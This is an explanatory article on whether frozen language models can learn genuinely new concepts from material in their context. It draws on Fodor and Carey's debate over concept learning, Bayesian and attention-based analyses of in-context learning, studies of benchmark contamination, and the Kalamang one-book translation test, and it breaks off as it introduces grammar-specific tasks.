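# Whether frozen language models can acquire new concepts from material in context

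## What a frozen model is and what would count as a new concept

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. It writes text by repeating this step, which lets it answer questions, translate or write code. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training sets by running the program over a very large body of text. After training, the developer usually fixes the weights and releases the model. The model is then *frozen*, and anything new has to reach it as text in its input, called the *context*.

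Developers have practical reasons for freezing models. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on software agents built around language models, cites the cost and complexity of continual retraining. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) adds that each round of teaching puts older knowledge at risk and produces a different model file from the one that benchmark reports and certifications refer to.

People nonetheless give frozen models material newer than their training every day, such as this week's news, a firm's internal manual, or the rules of a newly invented game. The models clearly pick up facts this way. It is much less clear whether they can pick up a new concept, meaning one that training did not supply. They might only be adding facts to the concepts they already have, or recombining those concepts. A system's *ontology* is the set of concepts in which it represents the world, so the question is whether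 context can change a frozen model's ontology or only what the model represents with it.

### How a frozen model handles a new document

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A table in the weights gives each token a list of numbers, its embedding, and these lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with *attention*, which computes a query for each token, compares it with a key for every token up to that point, and mixes in those tokens' values in proportion to the match. This is how the word "it" can carry information about a noun several sentences back. A small neural network, the feed-forward network, then transforms the result. The layer's output is the token's *hidden state*, and researchers call the hidden states across all layers the model's internal states. The model uses the last token's hidden state from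 the final layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Training runs the same machinery with an addition. As Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, set out, the training procedure computes a loss over each text x₁, …, x_T:

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

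The loss is large when the model gave a low probability to the tokens that came next, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. A frozen model's weights stay fixed while it is in use. Suppose a user pastes in two pages on an unfamiliar board game and then asks a question about it.

1. The tokenizer cuts up the pages, and the model looks up the same embeddings that it would use for any other text.
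2. Each layer computes keys and values for the tokens of the pages and keeps them in a temporary store, the key-value cache.
3. As the tokens of the question pass through the layers, attention draws on that store, so their hidden states differ from what they would have been without the pages.
4. The probabilities of the next tokens shift, and the answer follows the rules of the game.

A frozen model's embedding table, the matrices that produce its queries, keys and values, and its feed-forward weights do not change as it processes a context. Material in the context can change the model's behaviour, but the effect disappears when the material is removed. This temporary change in behaviour, with no change to the weights, is *in-context learning*. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) describes it in much the same terms.

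There is an exact sense in which context behaves like a change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, write A(x) for the output of attention at a token x on its own, A(C, x) for the output at the same token after a context C, and W for the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network. With the context present, the network computes W·A(C, x). The same numbers come out if one removes the context and replaces W with W + ΔW, where

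ΔW = W (A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) shows why: the last two factors cancel to 1, and W (A(C, x) − A(x)) remains, which is exactly the contribution that went missing with the context. The change is of rank one. It alters what W does along the single direction A(x) and leaves every direction at right angles to it alone. No computer ever carries out this edit, and a different token x would need a different one. (Full transformers, the type of network behind these models, also have connections that skip layers, and these add a second term.)

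The theorem is a mathematical equivalence that holds for any context, even gibberish, and for any weights, even the random ones a model has before training. It therefore does not show that context can teach a frozen model whatever retraining could, and it leaves open which useful changes a given document can bring about.

Context is also limited in length. The limit, called the *context window*, has grown from about 4,000 tokens in early GPT models to more than 200,000, according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026). Material that does not fit, or that has to last beyond one session, goes into a store outside the model. Another survey, *AI Meets Brain* (2025), separates three kinds of memory: the frozen parameters (another word for weights), the context window, and external storage. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) describes external storage as a process in which, at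 each step, a retrieval function uses the current observation to select an item from the store. The model then acts on that item, the instructions, and the observation together. Such a system may write new notes after every task and so behave differently later, but a note affects the model only when software puts its text back into the context, so external memory is a way of choosing what the context contains.

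### What it takes to have a concept

Cognitive scientists mostly treat concepts as mental representations, the parts from which a mind builds thoughts. A rival tradition in philosophy treats a concept as an ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Concepts* (2005) gives the example of CAT, which on this view might be the ability to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. The second approach is more workable for language models, because an experimenter can observe what a model does with a word far more easily than how the model represents the word.

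On this working definition, a learner has a concept if it can sort new cases, draw the inferences that belong to the concept, and combine the concept freely with others. For example, someone who classes an animal as a whale will infer that it is a mammal. According to conceptual role semantics, which has an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, grasping a content consists entirely in being ready to draw such inferences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces the requirement of free combination to the philosopher Gareth Evans, who called it the generality constraint. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that birds fly and has the concept of a fish can also think that fish fly, even though that is false.

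This definition is based on performance, so it does not settle whether a language model's words refer to anything, and a model could meet it without understanding in any richer sense. Many philosophers hold that links between a thinker and the world help to fix what a concept refers to, which is why a person who believes that arthritis can occur in muscles may still be thinking about arthritis.

An inert representation is easily mistaken for a concept but does not count as one here. Lepori and colleagues call a representation *inert* for a task if a researcher can decode it from a model's hidden states but it plays no causal part in the model's response. Finding a structure inside a model is therefore evidence that the model has encoded information, but not yet that it can use it.

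### Four grades of novelty

Some new concepts require more of a learner than others. Suppose a small child helps in a kitchen, lifts things, and has some concept of heaviness. If her father tells her that the flour is heavier than the sugar, she learns a fact but no new concept.

A child hears her grandmother call a pan *schwer* as she picks it up, and works out that this is German for "heavy". The child has gained a *new label*, a word for a concept she already had.

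The family also has a private word, "hugger", for anything that has no handle and is too heavy to lift with one hand. This is a *new composite concept* for her. No one outside the house uses the category and she has never met it, but she already knows its parts (heavy, hand, handle), so a one-sentence definition is enough to teach it to her.

A *revised concept* is an existing concept whose meaning or boundary has changed, so that old inferences have to go. In *Précis of The Origin of Concepts* (2011), the psychologist Susan Carey reports that children are confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs 0 grams. They infer that it weighs nothing because it feels like nothing. To reach the adult concept of weight, they have to drop that inference and accept that every piece of matter weighs something. Telling a child the weight of one particular piece might correct one belief without changing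 the child's concept of weight.

Density is harder still. On Carey's account, the child's concept of heaviness combines what adults separate as weight and density, and the combined concept is coherent for her. Density is a *new primitive concept* for the child, meaning one she cannot define from the concepts she has, because any definition would have to mention weight in the adult sense, which she also lacks. Carey finds that many secondary-school pupils never separate the two. Carey also finds that individual children are consistent across different tasks, such as ordering objects by weight and sorting matter from non-matter, which is part of her evidence that a whole system of concepts is changing rather than a single answer.

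Carey's case also shows that the last two grades overlap. Revising the concept of weight and acquiring the concept of density happen together, and each depends on the other.

The grade of a concept also depends on the learner. Density is a composite for an adult who has the concepts of weight and volume, because the adult can define it briefly in terms of them. A model trained on much of the web has seen the vocabulary of nearly every science and trade, so a concept that seems radically new to a human reader may be a composite with a short definition for the model. Nobody has an inventory of a model's concepts to check this against. Carey argues that learning can produce new primitives, a claim the philosopher Jerry Fodor rejected.

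Giving an old word a new meaning need not change any concept. If a document stipulates that "heavy" means "blue", a reader can treat "heavy" as a new label for blue without changing their concept of heaviness or of blue.

### Four tests for a claimed case

Four tests help to separate the acquisition of a concept from things that resemble it.

1. The model uses the concept on instances that the context did not show.
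2. The model combines the concept with other knowledge.
3. The concept holds against an older meaning that conflicts with it.
4. Neither contamination nor copying explains the success.

A model that only repeats sentences from a document has not shown that it learned a concept from it, so the first thing to test is whether it can use the concept on new instances. Passing this test is weak evidence on its own, because a model can extend a category to new members by selecting a concept it already has. In *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models lists of four words from one category, such as birds, and measured how much each list raised the probability of other words. Members of the category gained more than non-members, so the models passed. The researchers then averaged the embeddings of the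 four words and applied the same linear transformation for every list. For lists not used to fit the transformation, this predicted the context's effect on the hidden states to more than 80% of the attainable level in most layers. A more flexible method, which could have tailored the transformation to each list, did no better. The most likely explanation is that the context strengthens features that the embeddings already carry. The researchers also warn that the categories were presumably familiar to the models.

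Testing whether a model can combine a new concept with others reveals inert representations. A model that has a concept of a new game piece should be able to do more than continue a list of legal moves. It should also be able to work out how many of the pieces fit on a chessboard, or what would follow if the piece could also jump.

The conflict test applies only where the learner has an older meaning to overcome, so it is of little use for an invented word. Where it applies, it is hard to pass, because learners tend to interpret new material in old terms. Carey notes that learners must at first interpret every new word using concepts they already have. Children who have built their idea of number on counting interpret lessons about fractions in terms of the counting numbers, and by her account half of the college-bound American students who take the SAT, a university entrance examination,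 do not understand fractions and decimals. A single correct answer right after a redefinition is therefore weaker evidence of a new concept than correct inferences further on, where the old meaning would give a different result.

Passing all four tests shows that a model has gained a concept from its context, but establishing the grade requires a separate argument about what the model could already define.

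### Why contamination makes the question hard to test

*Contamination* means that the training data contains material that a test treats as new. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways this happens. Crawlers that collect training text pick up the test's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that reword its problems. Developers include similar questions in later rounds of training, and some deliberately add test items to raise a score. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite audits that found contamination of up to 45% on commonly used benchmarks. They warn that even tests with restricted access, such as one built around Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, may leak through derived datasets or training on the output of other models.

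Searching for copied text can miss test problems that are reworded in the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training text of the model Olmo 3 for passages that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They examined all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the much larger pretraining data. They found at least one such duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming-contest site CodeForces. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

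Their second result is a bigger problem for testing whether a model has acquired a new concept. They trained Olmo 3 further on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by about as much on the other half, even though the model had not been trained on any version of those items. The first test measures success on new instances, and leaked material can produce that success as well as supply memorised answers.

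Leaked test sentences do not always raise scores, though. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) trained translation-capable models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights and mixed test sentences into the training text. When a sentence appeared together with its translation, scores on BLEU, a 100-point measure of word overlap with a reference translation, rose by up to 30 points in the larger model, and the average inflation was 2.5 times that in the smaller one. Sentences without their translations had small and inconsistent effects. For languages that were almost absent from the rest of the training text, the leaks had no measurable effect. This is somewhat reassuring for tests built on very rare languages, but the experiment did not go beyond 8 billion weights, and the inflation grew with model size.

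Experimenters can invent their material, so that no copy of it exists, or train a model on text they control. Inventing material keeps answers out of the training text better than it keeps concepts out. A newly devised card game appears nowhere on the web, but it may use trumps, tricks and bidding, which appear there thousands of times. A model may then play the new game well by recognising an old one under new names. To rule that out, an experimenter has to know what the training text contained and what a learner could have built from it.

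## Whether a fixed learner can go beyond what it can already express

Philosophers asked what a learner can build from a fixed stock of concepts long before language models existed. If every new concept is a combination of old ones, a learner whose basic concepts and rules of combination never change can reach only the concepts those rules allow. Jerry Fodor argued that all learners, including children, fit this description, and a frozen language model seems to fit it too.

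### Fodor's argument against concept learning

Fodor made the argument in *The Language of Thought* (1975) and restated it at a symposium transcribed in Niyogi and Snedeker's *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (2005). The argument has three premises.

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about it and confirm the hypothesis with evidence.
2. Learners have to state the hypothesis in concepts they already have. Nobody can learn a primitive concept this way, because stating the hypothesis would take that very concept.
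3. Most concepts are primitive.

It follows that people do not learn most of their concepts.

A standard laboratory task makes the second premise plausible. *The End of Radical Concept Nativism* (Rule and Piantadosi, 2025) describes experiments in which people see objects of various shapes, colours and sizes and work out which ones count as a "dax". If a dax is anything small or red, a participant who gets this right already had the concepts SMALL, RED and OR, and has found out which combination the word stands for. Fodor called this belief fixation and denied that it was concept learning. A participant without the concept RED could never frame the right hypothesis, however many examples they saw. Rule and Piantadosi compare this to the way no program written in Python lets Python express something it could not express before.

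Most critics attacked the third premise, arguing that everyday concepts have definitions or some other inner structure. Fodor's later version, which he presented at the symposium and then set out in *LOT 2* (2008), doesn't need that premise. He argued that anyone who can think about being a C has the concept C. To frame the hypothesis that a concept expresses being a C, one has to think about being a C, so "you can't learn a concept you don't already have." For example, to learn that a bachelor is an unmarried man, one has to think about unmarried men, and anyone who can do that already has the concept BACHELOR. By this argument, a child who hears her family's definition of "hugger" learns only a label for a concept she already has.

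This goes too far if having a concept includes being able to use it. Rule and Piantadosi read Fodor as suggesting in 1981 that a complex concept might at first be available only as a hypothesis, and become available to memory, reasoning and perception once the learner has confirmed it. That would be a real change in the learner, of a kind that tests of language models can detect. But by 2005 Fodor rejected any account on which having a concept consists in skills such as sorting. He thought people sort things by thinking about them, so sorting is a symptom of having the concept.

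Fodor did not conclude that all unlearned concepts must be present from birth, because experience might produce them without supplying evidence, as when a newly hatched bird imprints on its mother. Cain, in *50,000 Innate Concepts*, describes Fodor's distinction as one between learning, a rational process, and triggering, a brute causal one.

Fodor's argument also applies well beyond frozen models. Rule and Piantadosi point out that a neural network's design fixes in advance which weight settings are possible, and that training only selects among them. If Fodor is right, training does not create new concepts any more than reading does, so his argument alone cannot show that a frozen model is more limited than one still in training. Showing that would require separate evidence of how much less a context can do than a change of weights.

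### Carey's reply and children's counting

Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, rejects the first two premises but accepts that most everyday concepts are primitive. Her counterexample to the first premise is the indigo bunting, which finds north by the stars when it migrates. As nestlings, buntings watch the night sky turn and store the pattern of stars at the centre of its rotation. When researchers raised nestlings in a planetarium whose sky turned around a different point, the birds later steered by that point. Buntings compute a new representation from what they see, without weighing alternatives or testing anything.

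She argues that people form concepts for new kinds of object almost as easily. Someone who sees a kangaroo for the first time stores a concept that amounts to "same kind as that animal". This concept is not a definition, because the person can still revise everything they believe about kangaroos, even how kangaroos typically look.

In both cases the learner already has a role for the new representation to fill, such as "north" or "kind of animal". In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), Carey set out to explain how a learner could also acquire a new role, and her main example was counting. On her account, infants begin with one system that keeps track of up to three individual things and another that estimates larger quantities. Neither system can represent exactly seven, and the second cannot tell ten from eleven.

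Shortly after their second birthday, middle-class American children can recite the number words while pointing at objects one by one. At this stage the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d" would. Carey calls such words placeholders, because their only meaning comes from their order in the list. Over the next year and a half to two years, children learn what "one" means, then "two" about seven to nine months later, then "three" and "four". Meanwhile, they treat the number words they haven't learned yet as meaning something like "some". They may recite the list to ten and still be unable to hand over six objects.

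Then the child notices that the last word she says when counting three things is also her word for three things. She matches the order of the number words to the order of the quantities, so that each next word means one more object, and infers that this holds for the rest of the list. She now has exact meanings for the words "five" to "ten". Carey named this process Quinean bootstrapping, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

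Fodor's argument applies to the child's last inference. "The next word stands for a set with one more thing in it" is a hypothesis, and it seems nobody could form it without already having the idea of one more, which is a large part of what the story was meant to explain. Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, makes a similar objection. He allows that analogy and bootstrapping may bring a concept into use, but argues that they presuppose the expressive power Carey wants them to create. He distinguishes the concepts a person *possesses*, which could come into use, from those that are *manifest*, which are available for thought now. He argues that Carey's evidence about children concerns only the manifest ones.

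Carey answers that this sense of possessing a concept is empty, because every concept that anyone acquires is one they had the potential to acquire. Nobody disputes that newborns possess QUARK and DEMOCRACY in this sense. She concedes that if infants turned out to have enough logic to define the whole numbers, she would withdraw her claim that counting increases expressive power, but she would keep her account of how children actually come to count. Little is known about what logic infants have, so the dispute over counting remains open.

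### What a learner could express and what it has considered

A computer model by Piantadosi and colleagues, which Carey describes and criticises, shows how much a program can learn without expanding what it can express. The researchers gave the program the order of the number words, the concepts of sets with one, two, three and four members, and a general logic in which a rule could refer to itself. The program received sets of one to ten objects paired with the right words, searched through more than 11,000 hypotheses, and favoured short ones. It learned "one", "two" and "three" in the same order as children. After three or four words, it found a rule for the whole list: if the set has one member, answer "one"; otherwise, remove a member, apply the rule to what is left, and move one word along the list.

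The program could define all of these meanings from the start, but it could not apply "seven" until its search reached the general rule. Carey objects that nobody has shown that two-year-olds have this logic, which is a fair criticism of the model as an account of children. The model still shows that a learner can change a great deal without expanding what it could in principle express.

Rule and Piantadosi build their case against Fodor partly on this difference. They doubt that humans can gain any theoretical expressive power, because a modest set of operations is enough to define anything a computer could compute. But memory and time are limited in practice, and they think composing concepts changes what people can think. They also note that a learner doesn't need to hold every hypothesis in mind at once. Many programs of this kind generate candidates one at a time by sampling. Deigan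 (2022), in *Don't trust Fodor's guide in Monte Carlo*, likewise concludes that people can learn concepts by testing hypotheses without circularity, and that they plausibly learn some of them this way.

Twenty primitive concepts can form about ten trillion sequences of ten, allowing repeats. A learner that can express every meaningful sequence might still never find a particular one by searching, but a one-line definition makes the search unnecessary. Even if Fodor is right that learning cannot extend what a learner can express, a frozen model could gain a great deal from a document that points it to a combination it would otherwise never have tried.

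### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Statisticians have a precise version of Fodor's picture. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses and a *prior*, a probability for each one before any evidence comes in. After examples x₁ to xₙ, assuming that they are independent once the hypothesis is given, the probability of hypothesis h becomes

P(h | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(h) · P(x₁ | h) · … · P(xₙ | h)

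Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a language model does something equivalent when it reads examples. The documents in its training text are coherent over long stretches, so predicting the next word well requires inferring what kind of document it is in. When the context is a list of worked examples, the model infers what they have in common. Xie and colleagues use "latent concept" as a technical term for this shared factor, a hidden variable that governs how a text continues. They trained small networks on an artificial dataset built on this assumption, and the networks learned from examples in context. As in large models, the order of the examples mattered, and giving no examples sometimes worked better than giving a few.

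Suppose a hypothesis has a prior of 1 in 1,000 and each example is four times as likely under it as under its rivals. Its odds start at 1 to 999, and each example multiplies them by four. After five examples the odds are 1,024 to 999, so the hypothesis is more likely than all its rivals combined. After ten, its probability is 99.9%. A low prior is therefore a mild obstacle, since even a hypothesis with a prior of one in a million needs only ten examples to become more likely than its rivals combined.

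Evidence cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero, because Bayesian updating multiplies the prior. As Rule and Piantadosi put it, inference redistributes belief among existing hypotheses and cannot add new ones. If an ideal predictor's only hypotheses are that a coin lands heads 30% of the time or 70% of the time, its estimate of the chance of heads will never exceed 70%, even after a hundred heads in a row.

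*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) argues that the best possible prompt is enough for some target tasks, but others require changing the weights. This is because networks trained across many tasks come to behave like Bayesian predictors over the mixture of those tasks, and a prompt conditions that predictor.

It is less clear what counts as a prior of zero in a large language model. The model gives every token some probability, so it rules out no text completely. But it can still lack any internal procedure for predicting certain kinds of text well, which would have much the same effect. Absence from the training data does not establish a prior of zero. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, reports work in which transformers imitated a Bayesian predictor and also generalised to classes of function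 that were not in their training data.

There is also evidence that the account is only approximately true. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's current forecast must equal the average of the forecasts she expects to make after the next observation, which is called the martingale property. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work from the same year that found language models violate this property and concluded that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. The coin example, which is exact for an ideal predictor, is therefore only a guide to how a real one behaves.

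### What a prompt can change in one attention layer

The way attention works imposes a stricter limit. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, studied the effect of putting a prefix before a text, which they call the content. The prefix can be an ordinary prompt or a set of freely optimised vectors fed to every layer, which is the more powerful option.

Take a single attention head and one content token. Write sⱼ for how well its query matches the key of content token j. Without a prefix, the head gives token j the weight

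wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Z, where Z = Σᵣ exp(sᵣ)

and its output is t = Σⱼ wⱼ W_V xⱼ, where xⱼ is the vector for token j and W_V is the matrix that produces the values. Now add one prefix vector p with matching score s_p. The only effect on the content weights is an extra term in the denominator. If α is the share of attention that the prefix attracts,

α = exp(s_p) / (exp(s_p) + Z)

then each content token's weight shrinks from wⱼ to (1 − α)wⱼ, and the output becomes

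t′ = α W_V p + (1 − α) t

If the head divides its attention 60%, 30% and 10% among three words and the prefix then takes half, the words get 30%, 15% and 5%. No choice of p can change these proportions. The prefix also shifts the head's output in the direction W_V p, which is the same whatever the content is. A longer prefix can shift the output in more directions. Retraining can change the proportions because it changes the matrices that produce the scores sⱼ, so it can make the head give the third word more attention than the first.

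Petrov and colleagues infer that a prompt can bring out or combine skills a model already has, but may be unable to teach a skill that needs a new attention pattern. This fits their results with small models they trained, in which a tuned prefix could combine sorting with adding one, but could not make a model trained to sort in ascending order sort in descending order.

The result is exact only for a layer whose content inputs the prefix has not already changed, such as the first. The prefix shifts the inputs to the second layer, so the proportions can change there. Petrov and colleagues analyze two attention layers with nothing between them. In the second layer, the score between two content tokens gains terms that each depend on only one of the tokens, while the term that depends on both is only scaled down. Retraining could change more than the scale of that term. Real models have many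 layers with feed-forward networks in between, and the researchers leave open how far the limits apply to them.

The theorem also leaves a model considerable freedom in how it uses documents. If a user pastes in a rulebook and asks a question, the rulebook is the prefix and the question is the content. Only the proportions of attention among the words of the question stay fixed. How much each of these words attends to one rule rather than another depends on the rules, and nothing in the derivation prevents a model from looking up the right one.

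### The same change described as learning

The weight update that Dherin and colleagues derived is another description of this shift. Their formula also holds when one removes only part of a context, so it can be applied to the prefix alone. The prefix changes the attention output by t′ − t = α(W_V p − t). Putting this into their formula gives

ΔW = α W (W_V p − t) tᵀ / ‖t‖²

where W is the first feed-forward matrix. The update therefore adds nothing to the push.

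Dherin and colleagues also track the update as a model processes a context one token at a time. Each token adds a small change, and the sequence of changes has the form of gradient descent, the usual training procedure. They warn that this is mostly algebra, since one can write any series of additions in that form by choosing a suitable loss for each step.

The loss is meaningful in one simplified case. With linear attention, hand-chosen weights, and a context of paired numbers x and y, the update equals exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error in predicting y from x. Such a network does learn from its context in a recognisable sense. Fodor would have called this belief fixation, because the network learns only the coefficients of a function that the set-up had already required to be linear.

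### Prompts that let a fixed model compute almost anything

Other theorems appear to support the opposite conclusion. *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) proves that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function of a fixed-length vector to any accuracy, given the right prefix. Each prefix vector stores a location and the function's value there. The head attends most to the stored locations nearest the input, so its output is an average of the stored values, weighted toward the nearest.

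This is consistent with their earlier result. Everything specific to the function is in the prefix, so the head never has to change how content tokens attend to one another.

The prefix may need to be extremely long. For inputs on a sphere of dimension m, the length that Petrov and colleagues prove sufficient grows as ε to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²) as the permitted error ε shrinks. At m = 8, the smallest dimension the theorem covers, halving the error multiplies that length by 2³⁷⁸, a number with 114 digits. For a network whose weights can be trained, the usual estimate is a factor of 2⁸, or 256. Petrov and colleagues caution that their bound may be far from the best possible.

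Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, removed the need for special weights by proving that a single attention layer with random, untrained weights can approximate a broad class of smooth functions, given a suitable prompt of vectors. They calculate the prompt for each function by solving a system of linear equations. The random weights contain no information about the function, so everything specific to it must come from the prompt, and whoever calculates the prompt must already have the function.

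A third construction replaces the table of values with a program. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) designed one transformer of fixed size that can compute every computable function, each with its own finite prompt of ordinary tokens. The prompt is a program in a tiny language whose instructions move along one of two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the symbol found, or halt. The transformer interprets the program by writing out each step as text and reading that text back to recover the current state of the computation.

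The transformer must write out its steps, because earlier work showed that transformers of this type otherwise cannot even determine whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The prompt cannot simply list the answers, because it is finite and there are infinitely many possible inputs. However, the proof assumes exact arithmetic and a simplified form of attention that uses only the best match.

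These proofs show that fixed weights alone do not confine a model to a fixed set of tasks. Qiu and colleagues' transformer already has the maximum theoretical expressive power, and every new ability it shows comes from its context.

These results establish much less about trained models. Petrov and colleagues built their weights by hand and consider them unlikely to arise from training on real data. They say that determining which functions a given trained transformer can approximate is an open and considerably harder problem. Qiu and colleagues also built their interpreter by hand. Training on program code and worked solutions may well produce something like an interpreter, but finding out requires testing models.

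The prompts in these proofs also differ from teaching material. Each prompt fully specifies the function in the exact form the network needs. A grammar book or the rules of a game leave gaps for the reader to fill, and the hard part of learning from them is turning the description into something usable. In the proofs, a mathematician does that work before the model receives the prompt.

In their 2023 paper, Petrov and colleagues predicted that in-context learning in real models would succeed where the model has transferable skills, such as the basics of algorithms. They expected that it would probably fail at translating into a language the model has never seen, even with many translated sentences in the context. Researchers can test the translation prediction by giving a long-context model a description of a sufficiently obscure language.

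## Translating Kalamang and other little-documented languages from a grammar book

Garrett Tanzer and colleagues released a test of Petrov and colleagues' prediction in the same year, 2023. Machine Translation from One Book uses Kalamang, a language of the Karas Islands off West Papua. Kalamang has few speakers and almost no presence on the web, but the linguist Eline Visser published a grammar of about 500 pages in 2022. A model receives the grammar, a word list and about 400 *parallel sentences* (sentences paired with their translations), then has to translate 50 short sentences in each direction.

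Researchers still use the test. *Cartridges++* (2026), a paper on compressing what a model stores about long documents, includes a version contained in a single document of 138,435 tokens.

### How chrF scores a translation

The usual score for this test is chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the character sequences in a translation match those in a reference translation. Let P be the share of the translation's sequences that also occur in the reference, and R the share of the reference's sequences that occur in the translation. Both are averages over sequences of one to six characters, ignoring spaces. Then

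chrF = 100 · 5PR / (4P + R)

which gives R more influence than P. A variant, chrF++, also counts single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it is more sensitive to word order.

Neither score measures meaning. If the reference translation is "He is sick", then "He is ill" gets a chrF of 30, while "He is not sick" gets 45 because it shares more letters with the reference. Some translations can therefore be good even when the average is low, and some can be badly wrong even when it is moderate.

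### Gemini 1.5 and the human learner

Tanzer and colleagues also gave the task to a linguist who did not know Kalamang. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for translation from English into Kalamang. The linguist scored 57.0 chrF, and the best model at the time scored 45.8 with only parts of the grammar in its context. In 2024 Google put the whole grammar into Gemini 1.5 Pro's million-token context, and the model scored 59.1.

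Shaw and colleagues call this result better than human. Google's technical report made the weaker claim that the model was "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content," according to the trade publication Slator in *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation in Gemini 1.5 Pro Launch*. The weaker claim fits the numbers better. When Shaw and colleagues ran a comparable model on Kalamang, they estimated the standard deviation of its score at about 3 points. Gemini and the linguist were only 2.1 points apart, so they tied on this measure in this translation direction.

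The comparison also has flaws. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, point out that a person taking the test may learn from its sentences along the way. They also note that Google asked the learner, who was not fluent, to rate both the model's translations and the learner's own. The result is still a milestone for long contexts, and it goes against Petrov and colleagues' prediction, at least for short, simple sentences. But it doesn't show what the model took from the book.

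### Separating the examples from the explanations

A descriptive grammar mixes explanations with example sentences. One paragraph of Visser's book, for instance, explains that *lenget*, "villager", comes from *leng*, "village", and takes the ending *-at* when it is the last word of an object. A numbered example then gives the Kalamang for "He gathered the village people", with a label under each part of each word.

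Aycock and colleagues used the book's formatting to separate its explanations, about 81,000 words, from its examples, about 18,000 words. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and used chrF++ to score its translations of all 100 test sentences in both directions.

| Material in the context | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
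| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Separate word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 |

The examples alone did as well as the whole book for translation into English, with less than a fifth of the text. The whole book scored 3.6 points higher for translation into Kalamang, but that lead shrank to 0.7 when the researchers formatted the example sentences more cleanly and kept the labels. The explanations alone doubled the model's score with no reference material, but a plain word list raised it further.

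Aycock and colleagues attribute most of the differences to vocabulary. For 17 different set-ups, they counted how many of the distinct words in the test sentences appeared somewhere in the prompt, and fitted a straight line to the scores. For translation into Kalamang, this coverage accounts for 84% of the variation. Their published figures give a line of roughly

chrF++ ≈ 14.4 + 0.368 × coverage in per cent

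The whole book contains 45.7% of the Kalamang words needed for the test, so the line predicts a score of 14.4 + 0.368 × 45.7 = 31.2, and the model scored 34.4. The explanations contain 35.0% of the words, and with them the model scored only 22.6, below the 27.3 predicted from their vocabulary alone.

Coverage does not fully explain the gain from adding the explanations to the examples, though. Adding them raises coverage from 41.4% to 45.7%, which predicts a gain of 1.6 points, but the model gained 3.6. The other two points might come from grammar, but a difference that small on 100 sentences is not enough to establish it. Aycock and colleagues cite earlier work that found two systems must differ by about 3 points of chrF before more than 90% of people agree on which is better.

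Prompts with the same coverage could also produce very different scores. With all the book's parallel sentences in the context, without labels, the model scored 26.6 for translation into Kalamang. The researchers then used software to select five sentences for each word to be translated, choosing those with the most similar words. This cut the average prompt to about one eighteenth of its length and raised the score to 38.9. The model evidently had trouble finding the relevant sentences among more than a thousand. The selection made almost no difference for translation into English.

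The researchers also trained NLLB, a translation model with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's parallel sentences for an hour on one graphics processor. It scored 34.2 into Kalamang, about the same as Gemini with the whole book, but 28.6 into English, well below Gemini. NLLB was given none of the book's explanations, so a score in the mid-thirties into Kalamang is not evidence that a learner has used them.

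### Tasks that depend on grammar directly

A translator can often convey the gist of a short sentence with the right words in roughly the right order, so translation may be a poor test of grammar. Aycock and colleagues therefore added two tasks. In one, Gemini had to tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with two words swapped or all its words shuffled. In the other, called glossing, it had to label each part of each word with its meaning or grammatical function.

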